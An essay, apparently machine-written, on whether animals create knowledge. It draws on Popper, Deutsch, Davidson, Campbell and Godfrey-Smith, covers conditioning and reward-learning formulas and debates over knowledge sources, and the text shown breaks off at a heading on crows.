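# Do Animals Create Knowledge, and Could an Engineered Mind Differ in Kind from a Human One?

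## What counts as knowledge and what it would mean to create it

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how anyone comes to have it. For most of its history, it dealt with adult humans who hold beliefs and can give reasons for them. The field widened in the twentieth century. Biologists who study animal behaviour began to describe what animals know about food, rivals and places, and the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper proposed that science and biological evolution work in much the same way, by producing trial solutions and eliminating the ones that fail. According to Popper's position, called critical rationalism, knowledge grows when people guess at solutions and look for errors in their guesses. Nobody, on this view, ever gets a theory from data by induction, the supposed step from repeated observations to a general rule.

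The Oxford physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that can be created, and that dogs and crows are not. If he is right, no machine could surpass people in the way that people surpass dogs. Whether he is right depends on facts about animals, brains and machines, but also on what "knowledge" means, and participants in the debate do not all define it the same way.

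An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, shows the difficulty of saying what counts as knowledge. In *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a follower of Popper and Deutsch wrote that dogs have "no ability whatsoever to create knowledge". A reader asked what knowledge was and was told that it is information that solves a problem. The next question was whether, by that definition, a dog that learns to open a box to get food has created knowledge, and whether a child who learns the same thing has.

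By that definition the dog ends up with knowledge, because its problem was getting the food, and it now has the food. The author replied that the dog's genes had held the knowledge all along. That reply addresses where the information came from but not what makes something knowledge.

### Knowledge without belief

Popper (2001) gives the widest account of knowledge in *All Life is Problem Solving*. He starts from what he calls an almost trivial proposition, that animals can know something. A dog may know that its master comes home at about six in the evening on working days, and its behaviour makes this plain to anyone familiar with it. Such knowledge is an expectation, and the dog need not be aware of it. Popper gives a similar example from his own life, when he nearly fell going downstairs and only then realised that he had expected one more step. The dog's expectation is also a guess,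 because a railway strike would prove it wrong, though the dog may die without finding out that it had been taking a risk.

Popper anticipates the objection that it is only a figure of speech to say animals know things. He answers by appealing to homology, a likeness that two species owe to a common ancestor. A dog's nose is homologous with a human nose, and nobody thinks "the dog's nose" is a metaphor. Popper conjectures that some function of the dog's brain is homologous with human knowing in the same way. He goes further and says that trees know they may find water in deeper soil, and that flowers expect the evening to be colder and close up for it, though he adds that flowers understand nothing. Homology is weaker support for these claims, because a flower has no brain to compare with ours. Popper has to rely instead on likeness of function, since the flower is adapted, by whatever means,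 to a regularity in its surroundings.

Most of this knowledge comes before experience. A wild goose spots a fox and gives the alarm in a moment, but it could not recognise the danger without eyes suited to daylight and a readiness to pick out enemies at a distance. Both evolved through trial and error over many generations. Popper puts the innate share of our knowledge at 99 per cent, "or let us say 99.9 per cent", and regards the rest as modification of what is innate. He offers no way to measure the share, so the figure is best read as emphasis. For the dispute about dogs, the small remainder matters more than the inherited share, because a dog's genes do not specify a particular time such as six o'clock.

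Deutsch agrees with Popper that knowledge needs no knower, but defines it by persistence rather than expectation. In *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, a master's thesis that restates Deutsch's view, Molnar (2021) defines knowledge as information that tends to persist once a suitable physical system carries it and that helps cause its own copying, while most of its variants do neither. Genes qualify, and so does a good joke, which people retell but which stops being funny if someone changes the wrong word. Knowledge in this sense doesn't have to be true. Molnar accepts that misogyny counts because it has lasted, and an idea can spread by exploiting some quirk of human psychology without being right about anything else.

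The dog with the box doesn't fit this definition neatly. Its new habit persists in its brain as long as the food keeps coming, but the habit isn't copied unless other dogs imitate it. A human discovery that the discoverer never mentioned to anyone would fail the definition for the same reason, yet it would be odd to say that nothing had been discovered. A looser definition works better for judging a single animal. Knowledge in the broad sense is information that fits some problem or environment and guides action or helps keep itself in existence. This kind of knowledge doesn't require a conscious knower, and both Popper's flowers and the dog have it.

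### Explanation and reach

Deutsch cares most about a special class within this broad one, explanatory knowledge, which is an account of why something is so. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013), an interview, he contrasted it with the knowledge found in living things generally, which can only concern matters that once affected whether some gene spread. Quasars, the extremely bright cores of distant galaxies, never affected this, so life without people has no knowledge of them. Astronomers learned about them using physics that other people had worked out for quite different purposes.

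Deutsch uses "reach" to mean the power of an explanation to apply beyond the case that prompted it. He connects reach with being "hard to vary". Molnar illustrates the lack of that property with a Norse myth in which the constellations keep their shape because they are sparks fixed to the inside of a frost giant's skull. The myth would explain the constellations equally well with a bear's skull, or with something other than a skull, and it explains nothing else. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a hard-to-vary explanation of the seasons, because a different tilt would produce the wrong seasons. It also has reach, since it implies that July is winter in Argentina and that Mars, which is also tilted, must have seasons.

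Plenty of human knowledge lacks this reach. In *Knowledge Creation*, Hall, another follower of Deutsch, describes the Korean potters of the sixteenth century. The Japanese prized their work so highly that invading Japanese armies kidnapped many of them. The potters knew which clay to dig, how moist to keep it and how hot to run the kiln, but none of them could have explained what happens to clay in a fire. Chemists have since worked this out, and manufacturers have used the chemistry to refine their methods.

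Hall tells this story to show how much an explanation adds, and it does. It is also a reason not to set too strict a standard for animals. If only explanations count as knowledge, the best potters in their part of the world had very little. But if we count their rules of thumb, an animal can have knowledge even if it can't say why its trick works.

### Accounts that require belief

Popper and Deutsch can describe what the dog knows without deciding whether it believes anything. Most academic philosophers would begin with belief, because the traditional analysis treats knowledge as justified true belief.

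Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, keeps belief and truth but changes the method. He argues that philosophers should study knowledge itself rather than their concept of it, much as chemists study substances rather than what ordinary people think about them. In the chapter *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), he points out that scientists who study animal minds regularly speak of what animals know, and he argues that the word has a causal and explanatory role in their theories. He concludes that it refers to reliably produced true belief. Suppose a dog smells meat in one of two closed boxes and goes to the right one. On this view, the dog knows where the meat is if its nose is generally right about such things, even if it has no reasons and no opinion about its own nose, whereas a dog that chose the right box by luck would not know.

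Kornblith's view is closer to Popper's than it looks. *Hilary Kornblith, Scientific Epistemology*, a review of Kornblith's later work, describes a puzzle about inference. A traveller may sensibly generalise from one marine iguana to the rest, yet nobody who sees Barack Obama once at Heathrow expects to see him there every time. Kornblith answers that our cognitive mechanisms have built-in assumptions about which parts of the world stay the same. Popper would have called those assumptions innate expectations, but he would have refused to call the resulting inference an induction. Their real disagreement is about error. On the day of the railway strike, Popper's dog still has its conjectural knowledge, though it is false. Kornblith would say the dog has no knowledge on that point, because knowledge has to be true.

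Ernest Sosa, another American epistemologist, accepts reliable true belief as a lower grade of knowledge. He calls it animal knowledge, though people have it all the time too. A man who glances out of the window and sees the neighbour's dog in the yard has animal knowledge that it is there, because his true belief comes from a reliable competence, his eyesight. To have reflective knowledge, he must also be able to see that belief as reliably produced and as fitting with his other beliefs. Kornblith objects that reflection is an improvement only where it makes beliefs more reliable, and that Sosa has not identified two kinds of knowledge. Whoever is right, reflective knowledge differs from explanatory knowledge, since a Korean potter could have had excellent grounds for trusting his kiln rules without knowing why they held.

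Donald Davidson denied that a dog can even have beliefs. His essay "Rational Animals" discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a different tree, but the dog stands barking at the oak. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat is up there. Davidson asked what else the dog would have to believe. Does it think of the oak as an oak or just as a tree, and does it believe that trees grow? He argued that a belief gets its content from its place among many others. The blog Notes from the Wired summarises the essay as saying that belief, desire and intention require one another and also require language. *Donald Davidson*, a university teaching page, connects this with Wittgenstein's remark that a dog may expect its master to beat it but cannot expect him to do so tomorrow. Popper's dog, waiting for six o'clock, is roughly on the border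 between these two kinds of expectation.

Davidson's main argument adds that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, and that only users of language have that concept. In his example, a man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised because he grasps the contrast between what he believed and how things are. Popper drew almost the opposite lesson from his example of the missing stair, where surprise revealed an expectation that he had held without knowing it. Dogs can be startled too, and a good part of the disagreement is over how much to infer from that.

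In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies tests Davidson's argument on three readings of "the concept of belief": the full concept that psychologists study as theory of mind, a thinner idea of an objective reality, and an intermediate ability to attribute mental states. She finds that the argument fails on all three, partly because of evidence from developmental research. Children seem the hardest case for Davidson anyway, because babies have no language, and if the argument shows that Malcolm's dog has no beliefs, it shows the same of babies. If Davidson were right, animals would have no knowledge in Kornblith's or Sosa's sense, but they would still have it in Popper's sense, which doesn't require belief.

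### Having knowledge and creating it

The LessWrong post was about creating knowledge, and a creature can have a great deal of knowledge without having created any. Hall retells an example from the physicist Chiara Marletto, in which a mole cricket digs a hole in a garden and a child fills it in. The cricket then digs an almost identical hole, and does so again each time the child fills it in. Natural selection built this know-how into the cricket's DNA over many generations, so the cricket uses knowledge when it digs but doesn't create any.

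Knowledge creation is the appearance of fitted information that was not already present in genes, a teacher, a program or the data. Including data in the list excludes mere recording. For example, a footprint adds information about a boot to the mud, but all of that information came from the boot.

Deutsch uses stronger language. In a passage that Hall quotes, he says that only creative thought and biological evolution achieve "unpredictable creation ex nihilo", or creation from nothing. Hall is uneasy about the phrase, but the alternative troubles him more. He reasons that if inventors only rearranged older ideas, those ideas were rearrangements too, and the knowledge of how to build an iPhone must go back to the cave painters and eventually to the Big Bang. This does not follow, because an arrangement can carry information that its parts lack, as a sentence carries information that its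 letters don't. A process that produces new arrangements and keeps the ones that fit has created something, whatever it started from.

On this point Popper is more generous to animals than some of the people who invoke him. Popper, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, an earlier lecture, divides knowledge into a subjective and an objective sort. Subjective knowledge consists of inborn dispositions to act and the modifications an individual acquires. Objective knowledge consists of theories, open problems and arguments, which exist in language and outside anyone's head. He compresses the way knowledge grows into a formula:

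P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

In Popper's formula, a problem (P₁) leads to a tentative theory (TT), error elimination (EE) removes what is wrong with it, and the result raises a new problem (P₂). Popper holds that the formula applied to animals and primitive man before it applied to science. Human languages allow description and argument, which in his view no animal language does. Scientists can therefore put a theory into words and eliminate it by criticism, whereas the believer, "whether animal or man", perishes along with the false belief.

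A critical rationalist website's page on *A World of Propensities*, the book that contains the 1989 lecture with the six o'clock dog, reports without objection that animals can have knowledge and praises Popper for linking knowledge with expectation. The LessWrong author describes the post as an updated version of critical rationalism that includes some of Deutsch's ideas.

It is hard to reconcile the two by saying that the dog has knowledge but evolution created all of it, because Popper also allows for acquired modifications, such as what the dog knows about six o'clock. He also thought that trial and error was the only method available to the earliest animals, in their movements as well as their mutations. Still, he never says in these lectures that a single dog creates knowledge, and it would be going too far to attribute that claim to him.

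### Three tests

The question about the dog and the box runs several questions together. It helps to take them separately and to give each a name.

- **Novelty:** is the fitted information new to the individual?
- **Source:** was it absent from the individual's genes and teachers?
- **Reach:** does it explain, so that it applies beyond the original case?

Novelty is the easiest to check, since an experimenter can compare what an animal does before and after, but source is harder to check. A reader in the LessWrong thread said that only two pods of orcas in the world strand themselves on beaches to seize seal pups, and that there is evidence that adults teach this to the young. If so, a young orca that picks up the technique has learned something new to it without creating any knowledge. The knowledge came from whichever orca did it first, or from a long line of them.

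The source test also has to be the same for everyone. The LessWrong author holds that no teacher can transfer knowledge directly into a mind, and that a pupil always has to recreate it by guessing and criticism. By that standard, a child who is shown how to open a box still creates the knowledge afresh. Perhaps so, but then it is fair to ask why a dog that is shown the same thing does not. The author's answer was that the child will go on to open boxes in ways no dog ever can. That may well be true, but it is a point about reach and does not show where either of them got their first method of opening the box.

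Reach can be tested in a creature that cannot talk, because an explanation ought to make a difference to behaviour. Requiring the explanation to be in words would rule out every animal before the experiment began. Suppose a dog has learned to open a box by lifting a latch. An experimenter can swap the latch for a bolt that looks quite different but holds the lid in the same way, or leave the latch in place and disconnect it from the lid. A dog that has only linked a movement with a reward should keep making the movement, while a dog with some grasp of why the lid stays shut should quickly do something else. Success with a box that merely resembles the old one proves little, because habits carry over to similar-looking cases without any understanding.

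The answers can come out in almost any combination, as a few cases show.

| Case | New to the individual? | Absent from genes and teachers? | Explains and reaches further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole cricket digging its hole | No | No | No |
| Young orca that learns beach hunting from adults | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Dog that learns to open a box | Yes | In dispute | Not shown |
| Potter who first hit on the right kiln heat | Yes | Yes | No |
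| Pupil who learns from a teacher why there are seasons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Astronomer who first worked out what a quasar is | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By the definition above, the potter created knowledge too. Critical rationalists who deny that animals create knowledge often argue as if only the last row counted.

### Difference in kind and difference in degree

Deutsch's larger claim is that people and dogs differ in kind. Two minds differ in kind if one can reach results that the other cannot, however much time, memory and equipment the other is given. Anything less is a difference in degree. A computer and a clerk with a pencil differ only in degree when they multiply the same two numbers, even if the clerk needs a month. Bees see ultraviolet light and people do not, but this is also a difference in degree, since a suitable camera makes up for it. On Deutsch's view, a dog given an observatory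 and a thousand years would be no nearer to a theory of quasars. Equipment here means things like notebooks and telescopes. It excludes other minds that do the thinking, because otherwise a dog could be credited with a theory that an astronomer worked out.

The LessWrong author insisted that a creature can create either any knowledge or none at all. When a reader pressed the point, the author offered to say instead that anything short of a universal knowledge creator had "zero—or approximately zero" potential to create knowledge. A dog with zero potential differs from a person in kind, but a dog with approximately zero potential can create a little knowledge, so the difference, even if enormous, may be one of degree.

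A claim about kind is also hard to support with evidence, because it means that no amount of time or help would be enough. No number of dogs failing can establish it, while one clear success would refute it. Popper made the same point about white swans and a single black one. Anyone who defends a difference in kind therefore has to give some account of what dogs lack, beyond listing things no dog has done. Popper proposes a language that can describe and argue, and Deutsch proposes the creativity that produces explanations. Hall concedes that nobody yet understands that creativity well enough to program it.

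## Natural selection and reward learning as sources of animal skill

The followers of Deutsch who say that a dog creates no knowledge accept that it has skills, but they credit those skills to natural selection and treat whatever the dog learns as a small adjustment to what it inherited. Whether this is fair depends on how selection and learning work and what each adds.

### How selection leaves information in genes

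Suppose that one bacterium in a thousand carries a DNA copying error that alters an enzyme, allowing the cell to digest a sugar common in its surroundings. The sugar did not cause the error. Most copying errors do nothing useful, and some kill the cell. This one lets its carriers leave 10 per cent more descendants than other cells in each generation, so the ratio of carriers to other cells grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. After 100 generations the ratio has grown nearly 14,000-fold, and about 93 per cent of the population carry the altered enzyme. The population's DNA is now better suited to a place where that sugar is common, even though no individual cell learned anything.

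The American psychologist Donald Campbell took this process as the model for every gain in knowledge. His last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997), restated a scheme he had set out in 1960, called blind variation and selective retention. The scheme requires a source of variations, a consistent process for selecting among them, and a way to preserve and copy the successful ones. By "blind" Campbell meant only that the variations go beyond what is already known. He argued that foresight draws on knowledge already achieved, so whatever is new in a step forward must have started out as blind as the attempts that failed.

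That argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much of a search is blind. For example, a locksmith who has narrowed a six-digit combination to ten possibilities tries those ten blindly, but most of the work was ruling out the other 999,990.

Selection also produces less tidy results than the example of the bacteria suggests. Sharks and killer whales have similar bodies, although the killer whale is more closely related to the bear than to the shark. Campbell explains that the laws of hydrodynamics and the advantage of speed to a predator helped to select both shapes. The same laws helped to select the squid's shape, but selection started from a very different ancestor. A shark's genes therefore contain information about water mixed with a good deal of information about the shark's ancestry.

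Nobody in this debate doubts that natural selection creates fitted information, but in 1995 Campbell decided that calling bodily adaptations "knowledge" was a needless obstacle to talking with traditional philosophers. He kept the word for processes such as seeing and trial-and-error learning, which spare an animal life-and-death tests. On this usage, the learning dog has knowledge and its genes have none, the reverse of the LessWrong author's view.

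### Learning as selection within a lifetime

Selection among genes is slow, since each test takes a generation, and failure often means death. An animal that can try actions and drop the bad ones during its own life avoids much of this delay and danger. It needs signs of success or failure that arrive sooner than surviving descendants do, and pleasure, pain and taste provide them. Campbell called such stand-ins "vicarious" selectors. For instance, an inherited liking for sweetness stands in for the value of sugar to an animal short of energy. It fails with saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy.

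Campbell's hierarchy is nested because trial-and-error learning is variation and selection inside an animal, and the animal is itself the product of variation and selection among genes. He claimed that all genuine increases in fit to the environment come from blind variation and selective retention. He also held that any shortcut past that process, such as eyesight, was itself produced by earlier blind variation and selection, and still involves some of its own "at some level".

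The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged similar ideas into a ladder of four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can test an action in their heads and reject it without performing it, so a bad idea need not kill them. At the top are Gregorian creatures, which use thinking tools made by others, especially language. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) examines this ladder and partly revises it.

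Godfrey-Smith's main correction is to add a missing level, for animals that can learn by classical conditioning. Such an animal learns that one event predicts another, and it needn't do anything to bring about either one. Pavlov's dogs, for example, regularly heard a bell before their food came, and they began to respond to the bell as they did to food. Godfrey-Smith calls animals that can learn this way Humean creatures, because David Hume described how ideas that occur together come to prompt each other.

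Learning by association needs only a simple mechanism. Suppose that nerve cells A and B both connect to a third cell, C, and that at first only A can make C fire. If B is often active when A is, the connection from B to C strengthens until B can make C fire without A. Learning from reward is more demanding, because the animal must register what its action led to and change its later behaviour accordingly.

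The spread of the two abilities among animals seems to match this difference. A 2013 review that Godfrey-Smith relies on reported classical conditioning in most groups of animals that have a left and a right side, including a worm with 302 nerve cells, and in one sea anemone. Reports of reward learning were patchier, covering bees, crabs and crickets but not spiders, wasps or any worm. Missing reports are weak evidence, as Godfrey-Smith says, since researchers may have run the wrong test or not published a failure. If the pattern holds, every animal that learns from reward can also learn by classical conditioning, but not the other way round. The lower part of Dennett's ladder would then still be right, with classical conditioning added as a rung below reward learning.

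Higher up Dennett's ladder, animals' abilities don't seem to follow a fixed order. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate, for example, and bees and rats make mental maps. Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett sometimes classifies animals as Popperian too readily. Dennett has counted any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter what it tries. That includes fish, and even classical conditioning would qualify. A Popperian creature in the full sense has to assess the consequences of an action before taking it. People can do this, and Godfrey-Smith regards some mammals and birds as possible cases.

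Classical conditioning, the extra rung, is awkward for Campbell because it improves an animal's fit to its surroundings without any obvious trial and error. Godfrey-Smith concludes that when selection produced the earliest of these psychological abilities, the result was "not more selection but something else". Campbell could reply that variation and selection among nerve connections must occur at some level, but "at some level" is so vague that it's hard to think of a finding that would refute him.

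Classical conditioning is also a poor candidate for knowledge creation. A dog that responds to a bell has only recorded a regularity already present in the events it witnessed.

### Thorndike's cats

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in slatted crates, with food outside. A cat could open the door by, for example, pulling a loop of string or pressing a lever. At first, a cat would bite the slats, push its paws through the gaps and claw at whatever it could reach until it happened to catch the loop. Thorndike timed the escape, then put the cat back. Over many trials the cat stopped making the useless movements and got out faster. Its times fell gradually and unevenly, without the sudden, lasting drop that Thorndike expected if the cat had understood how the door worked. He proposed that animals repeat actions that succeed and abandon actions that fail,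 a principle he called the law of effect.

In some of the tests, Thorndike opened the door himself when the cat licked or scratched itself, and the cats learned this too. These trials help show where the information came from. It is very unlikely that any ancestor of the cat left more descendants because licking opened doors. The cat inherited the ability to lick, a dislike of confinement, an appetite and a tendency to repeat whatever came before success, but it had to learn that licking worked in that crate.

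The cat also did not merely record the rule, as Pavlov's dog recorded the link between bell and food. Thorndike knew the rule but did not show it to the cat, which had no evidence of it until it licked. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about an animal in a cage with a lever. An animal capable only of classical conditioning could learn that food follows a press, but this would give it no reason to press the lever, so it would have to wait for a press to happen.

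So the cat passes the tests of novelty and source but does badly on reach. Nothing suggests it had any idea why licking opened the door, and there was no mechanism it could have understood. With practice, the licks shrank to a token movement.

### The arithmetic of prediction and reward

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for classical conditioning that makes learning depend on surprise:

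ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength with which a cue, such as a bell, predicts an outcome, such as food, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. The term λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present on that trial. The numbers α and β, each between 0 and 1, reflect how noticeable the cue is and how effective the outcome is. The difference in brackets is the error in the animal's prediction, and each trial removes a fixed fraction of it.

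Take a bell that means nothing to the dog at first, with λ at 100 and αβ at 0.5.

- **Trial 1:** the error is 100 − 0, so V rises by 50 to reach 50.
- **Trial 2:** the error is 100 − 50, so V rises by 25 to reach 75.
- **Trial 3:** the error is 100 − 75, so V rises by 12.5 to reach 87.5.

Suppose training continues until V is close to 100, and the experimenter then starts switching on a light with the bell. The bell already predicts the food, so almost no error is left, and the light gains almost no strength even though food always follows it. Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s. An animal that simply linked things occurring together would have learned about the light.

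Animals sometimes learn in ways the original formula doesn't predict. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime flavours, and later an unsweetened drink that tasted only of lime. For other rats, the lime drink was sweet. Afterwards the first group liked orange more than the second group did, as if they had worked out that the sugar must have gone with the orange. The formula changes the strength only of cues that are present, and the lime drink contained no orange, so it predicts no difference between the groups.

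Rewards often come at the end of several actions, and the earlier ones bring nothing by themselves. A related rule, temporal-difference learning, deals with this by letting the value of the next step count as a kind of reward:

change in value = learning rate × (reward + value of next step − value of this step)

Suppose a cat gets through a door by going to a kitchen counter, climbing onto it and jumping on the door handle, then finds food with a reward value of 100. The learning rate is again 0.5, and the cat completes the sequence on every trial.

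| After trial | Value of being by the counter | Value of being on the counter | Value of being on the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |

On the first trial, only the last step gains value, because it led directly to food. On the second, being on the counter gains value because it leads to the last step, which is now worth 50, and it gains half of that. On the third, being on the floor beside the counter gains value too. With enough repetitions, all three values approach 100, and the cat will head for the counter without having to picture the open door. Some researchers use associative models like this to explain ravens' apparent planning.

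None of this explains the first success, because all the values stay at zero until the cat has reached the food. If the cat had ten possible actions at each of three steps and chose among them at random, it would find the right sequence about once in a thousand attempts. A real cat presumably does better, and that difference needs explaining.

### The cat and the door handle

In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described to Deutsch a cat that climbs onto a countertop and opens a door by jumping on its handle. The cat has never seen another cat do this, or a person open a door that way. To Patel, this looked like Popper's cycle of conjecture and refutation, with the jump testing the cat's theory about the handle. He asked whether the cat must have at least a bounded form of creativity.

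Deutsch thought that an animal can behave in a new way without being creative. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest, he said, meets a pattern of trees it has never seen and has to steer between them in a way no wolf has before. The wolf's genes contain a program that produces behaviour to suit what the wolf senses, rather than instructions to turn left or right at particular trees. He considered this program more sophisticated than anything in robotics but not creative, because it would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He could easily imagine that a program for jumping onto branches would also work on door handles.

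He is right that new behaviour doesn't have to involve new knowledge. A pocket calculator will correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, using only the knowledge built into it at the factory.

Patel still found it hard to imagine an ancestral situation in which cats could have acquired the genetic knowledge that jumping on a metal rod moves a wooden plank out of the way. Deutsch answered that an animal living among bushes needs elaborate programs for getting through them, or it will get stuck and starve. He said a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no concept of briefly making matters worse in order to get out. He added that an animal could easily have a program for doing this if its ancestors had often needed one.

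That last remark makes the reply difficult to test. If a dog did back further into a bush to free itself, Deutsch could say that its ancestors must have met a lot of bushes. Any success can be credited to the ancestral environment as long as nobody has to describe that environment beforehand. To test the idea, its defenders would have to say in advance what the inherited program can't do, and someone would have to check that prediction on animals whose whole history is known. Patel's example doesn't provide such a test, because he gave no record of what his cat had tried or watched before.

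Whether Deutsch's remark about the next wolf offers a more definite test depends on what "the same circumstances" include. If they include everything the animal has experienced, two identical cats would behave alike, but so perhaps would two identical people. If they don't, the remark is false of any animal that learns.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each kitten in a litter to decide whether licking or scratching will open its crate. If the kittens learn, as Thorndike's results give good reason to expect, each will end up with the habit that opens its own crate. The kittens' genes cannot contain the results of the coin tosses, so each kitten's knowledge of which action works must have come from its own trials.

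Deutsch's explanation is therefore more plausible for the cat's first jump than for its later behavior. An inherited program may well include leaping at things that stick out and a readiness to try this when something is in the way. But if the cat then starts going straight to the counter whenever that door is shut, it is using information about a particular door, which its genes did not contain.

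### What "parameter tuning" leaves out

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* describes animals as having inherited algorithms that can be, "roughly speaking, parameter-tuned", which could explain the kittens' behavior. A parameter is an adjustable number in an otherwise fixed program, like the temperature setting of a thermostat. The values in the table above are also parameters, so the phrase is a fair description of Thorndike's cats.

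Tuning can create knowledge. A safe's combination is a setting of a few parameters, and someone who works it out has discovered something they did not know at the start. How much a learner creates depends on how many settings were possible and where the information used to select the good one came from.

The phrase "parameter tuning" also covers too much. It could describe how a child learns, since a child inherits a brain with a certain structure and, as far as anyone knows, learns largely through changes in the strength of connections within it. It could also describe gradient descent, the method that adjusts the numbers in an artificial neural network. A program loaded into a computer is physically a particular setting of the machine's memory, and the LessWrong author holds that dogs' brains are universal computers, just as people's are. If tuning can never create knowledge, it's doubtful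 that any person has created any.

A critical rationalist can narrow the claim by arguing that a dog's inherited program fixes what each parameter is for, and learning can only choose among the options the program provides. A person, on this view, can come up with a new kind of variable, such as the tilt of the Earth's axis, for which nobody was born with a setting in the brain. People can also decide that they were pursuing the wrong goal, whereas Thorndike's cat could not have reconsidered whether getting out was worthwhile.

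This is a much better argument, and the difference it describes may be enormous, but it concerns reach and does not answer the question of source.

### Are there only two sources of knowledge?

The view that evolution created the knowledge behind animal skill is part of Deutsch's broader claim that only natural selection and human minds create knowledge. *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge*, an episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything, calls this claim the "two sources hypothesis". The host, Bruce Nielson, is sympathetic to Popper and Deutsch but doubts the hypothesis. In *Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?*, he lists possible exceptions, including the immune system, animal behaviour, machine learning and robots.

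The immune system works by variation and selection inside the body. As certain white blood cells develop, they cut and rejoin segments of their own DNA more or less at random, so each ends up making an antibody with its own shape. Most shapes fit nothing the animal will ever meet. When an antibody binds to an invader, the cell that makes it multiplies. Gary Cziko's chapter on immunity in *Without Miracles* is subtitled "Selection by the Enemy". *The Evolving Mind* (1993) compares the search to finding the key to a given lock, and adds that this is only the beginning of the response. The successful cell's descendants mutate, those that bind the invader more tightly multiply more, and some remain in the body for years.

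In the 1890s the German scientist Paul Ehrlich thought that animals were born with the means to make every antibody they would need, a theory much like the one about the dog's genes. Early in the next century Karl Landsteiner found that animals could make antibodies against artificial chemicals that no ancestor could have met. In the 1970s Susumu Tonegawa showed how cells shuffle their DNA to produce such variety. Genes supply the DNA segments and the means of shuffling them, but don't specify which antibodies will turn out to be useful. An interview on Web of Stories describes the immune system and the brain as selection systems of this kind, able to deal with conditions to which natural selection could not have adapted them in advance.

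Nielson's robot learns to walk through genetic programming. A computer generates a population of random control programs, runs each on the robot or in a simulation, and scores how well the robot walks. It then copies the better programs with random changes, mixes parts of them together, and repeats the cycle. Discover describes how Torsten Reil, an Oxford researcher who went into animation, used evolution in this way to make digital characters move convincingly.

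Deutsch usually answers such examples by saying that the knowledge came from the programmer. He told Patel that if someone got rich from a machine that searched for profitable trades, the fortune would come from that person's idea of how to search. The person who sets up the robot's search likewise deserves credit for the scoring and for the building blocks of the programs. But that person did not already know which sequence of joint movements would work, or they could have typed it in. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that evolving programs have often done things their makers did not expect or intend.

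Surprise alone isn't proof, since people can be surprised by the result of a long addition. A stricter defender of the two sources might say that the successful gait was implicit in the simulation and the scoring rule from the start. But every theorem is implicit in the axioms in the same sense, so this argument would also imply that mathematicians create no knowledge when they prove theorems.

Another way to save the hypothesis is to trace each exception back to one of the two sources. This works quite well for the immune system, whose cells reproduce, mutate and compete, so it's reasonable to call the process small-scale biological evolution. It works less well for a cat's habits, because if we credit the cat's discoveries to natural selection on the grounds that it produced the cat, we must credit human discoveries to it for the same reason, which leaves only one source.

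*The Constructor Theory of Knowledge* asks whether a definition of knowledge could exclude the robot. Constructor theory, a framework in physics developed by Deutsch and Chiara Marletto, describes the world in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. It keeps Deutsch's idea of knowledge as information that helps itself to persist, and the robot's walking program seems to qualify, since it stays in the population because of what it does. In *Knowledge vs. Simul-Knowledge*, Nielson proposes putting all the exceptions into a separate category, "simul-knowledge", from Deutsch's phrase "a simulacrum of knowledge". He says this is remarkably easy because constructor theory already describes the category, provided nobody adds unstated criteria to it. This suggests that Deutsch's two sources need something that his own definition leaves out.

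The best candidate for the something extra is open-endedness. An immune system only ever finds molecules that bind to other molecules. The robot's search may find a better way to walk, but it will not find the robot somewhere to go. In each case the standard of success is fixed from outside, and progress stops when nothing within reach scores higher. Natural selection has continued for billions of years and produced eyes, wings and brains, because each new organism changes the problems that other organisms face. People change their own problems all the time. On this reading, Deutsch's two sources are the only known processes that can keep creating knowledge without any obvious limit, and Nielson's examples do not contradict that claim.

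Nielson and Johansen (2025) ask in *Campbell vs Deutsch* whether this picture of rare, open-ended growth is compatible with Campbell's view that knowledge grows at every level of nature. The two are compatible if Deutsch's side gives up the idea that only open-ended creation counts as creation. The LessWrong author defends that idea by asking how anyone would limit something that can create knowledge to a subset of problems. The immune system suggests an answer, since it is limited by its single fixed test, whether an antibody binds. A cat has many more tests, because hunger, pain, warmth and fear can each reward or punish what it does, but it is far from clear that a cat can ever invent a new one.

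## Tool making, causal reasoning and planning in crows and ravens

Researchers who work with crows and ravens usually keep records of each bird's past, which Patel did not have for his cat. These birds are corvids, a family that also includes rooks and jays. The best-studied tool user among them is the New Caledonian crow, which lives on a few islands in the South Pacific. It uses sticks to pull grubs and other food out of holes, and it cuts barbed strips from pandanus leaves. It is the only animal besides humans known to make hooks in the wild.

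### Betty's hook

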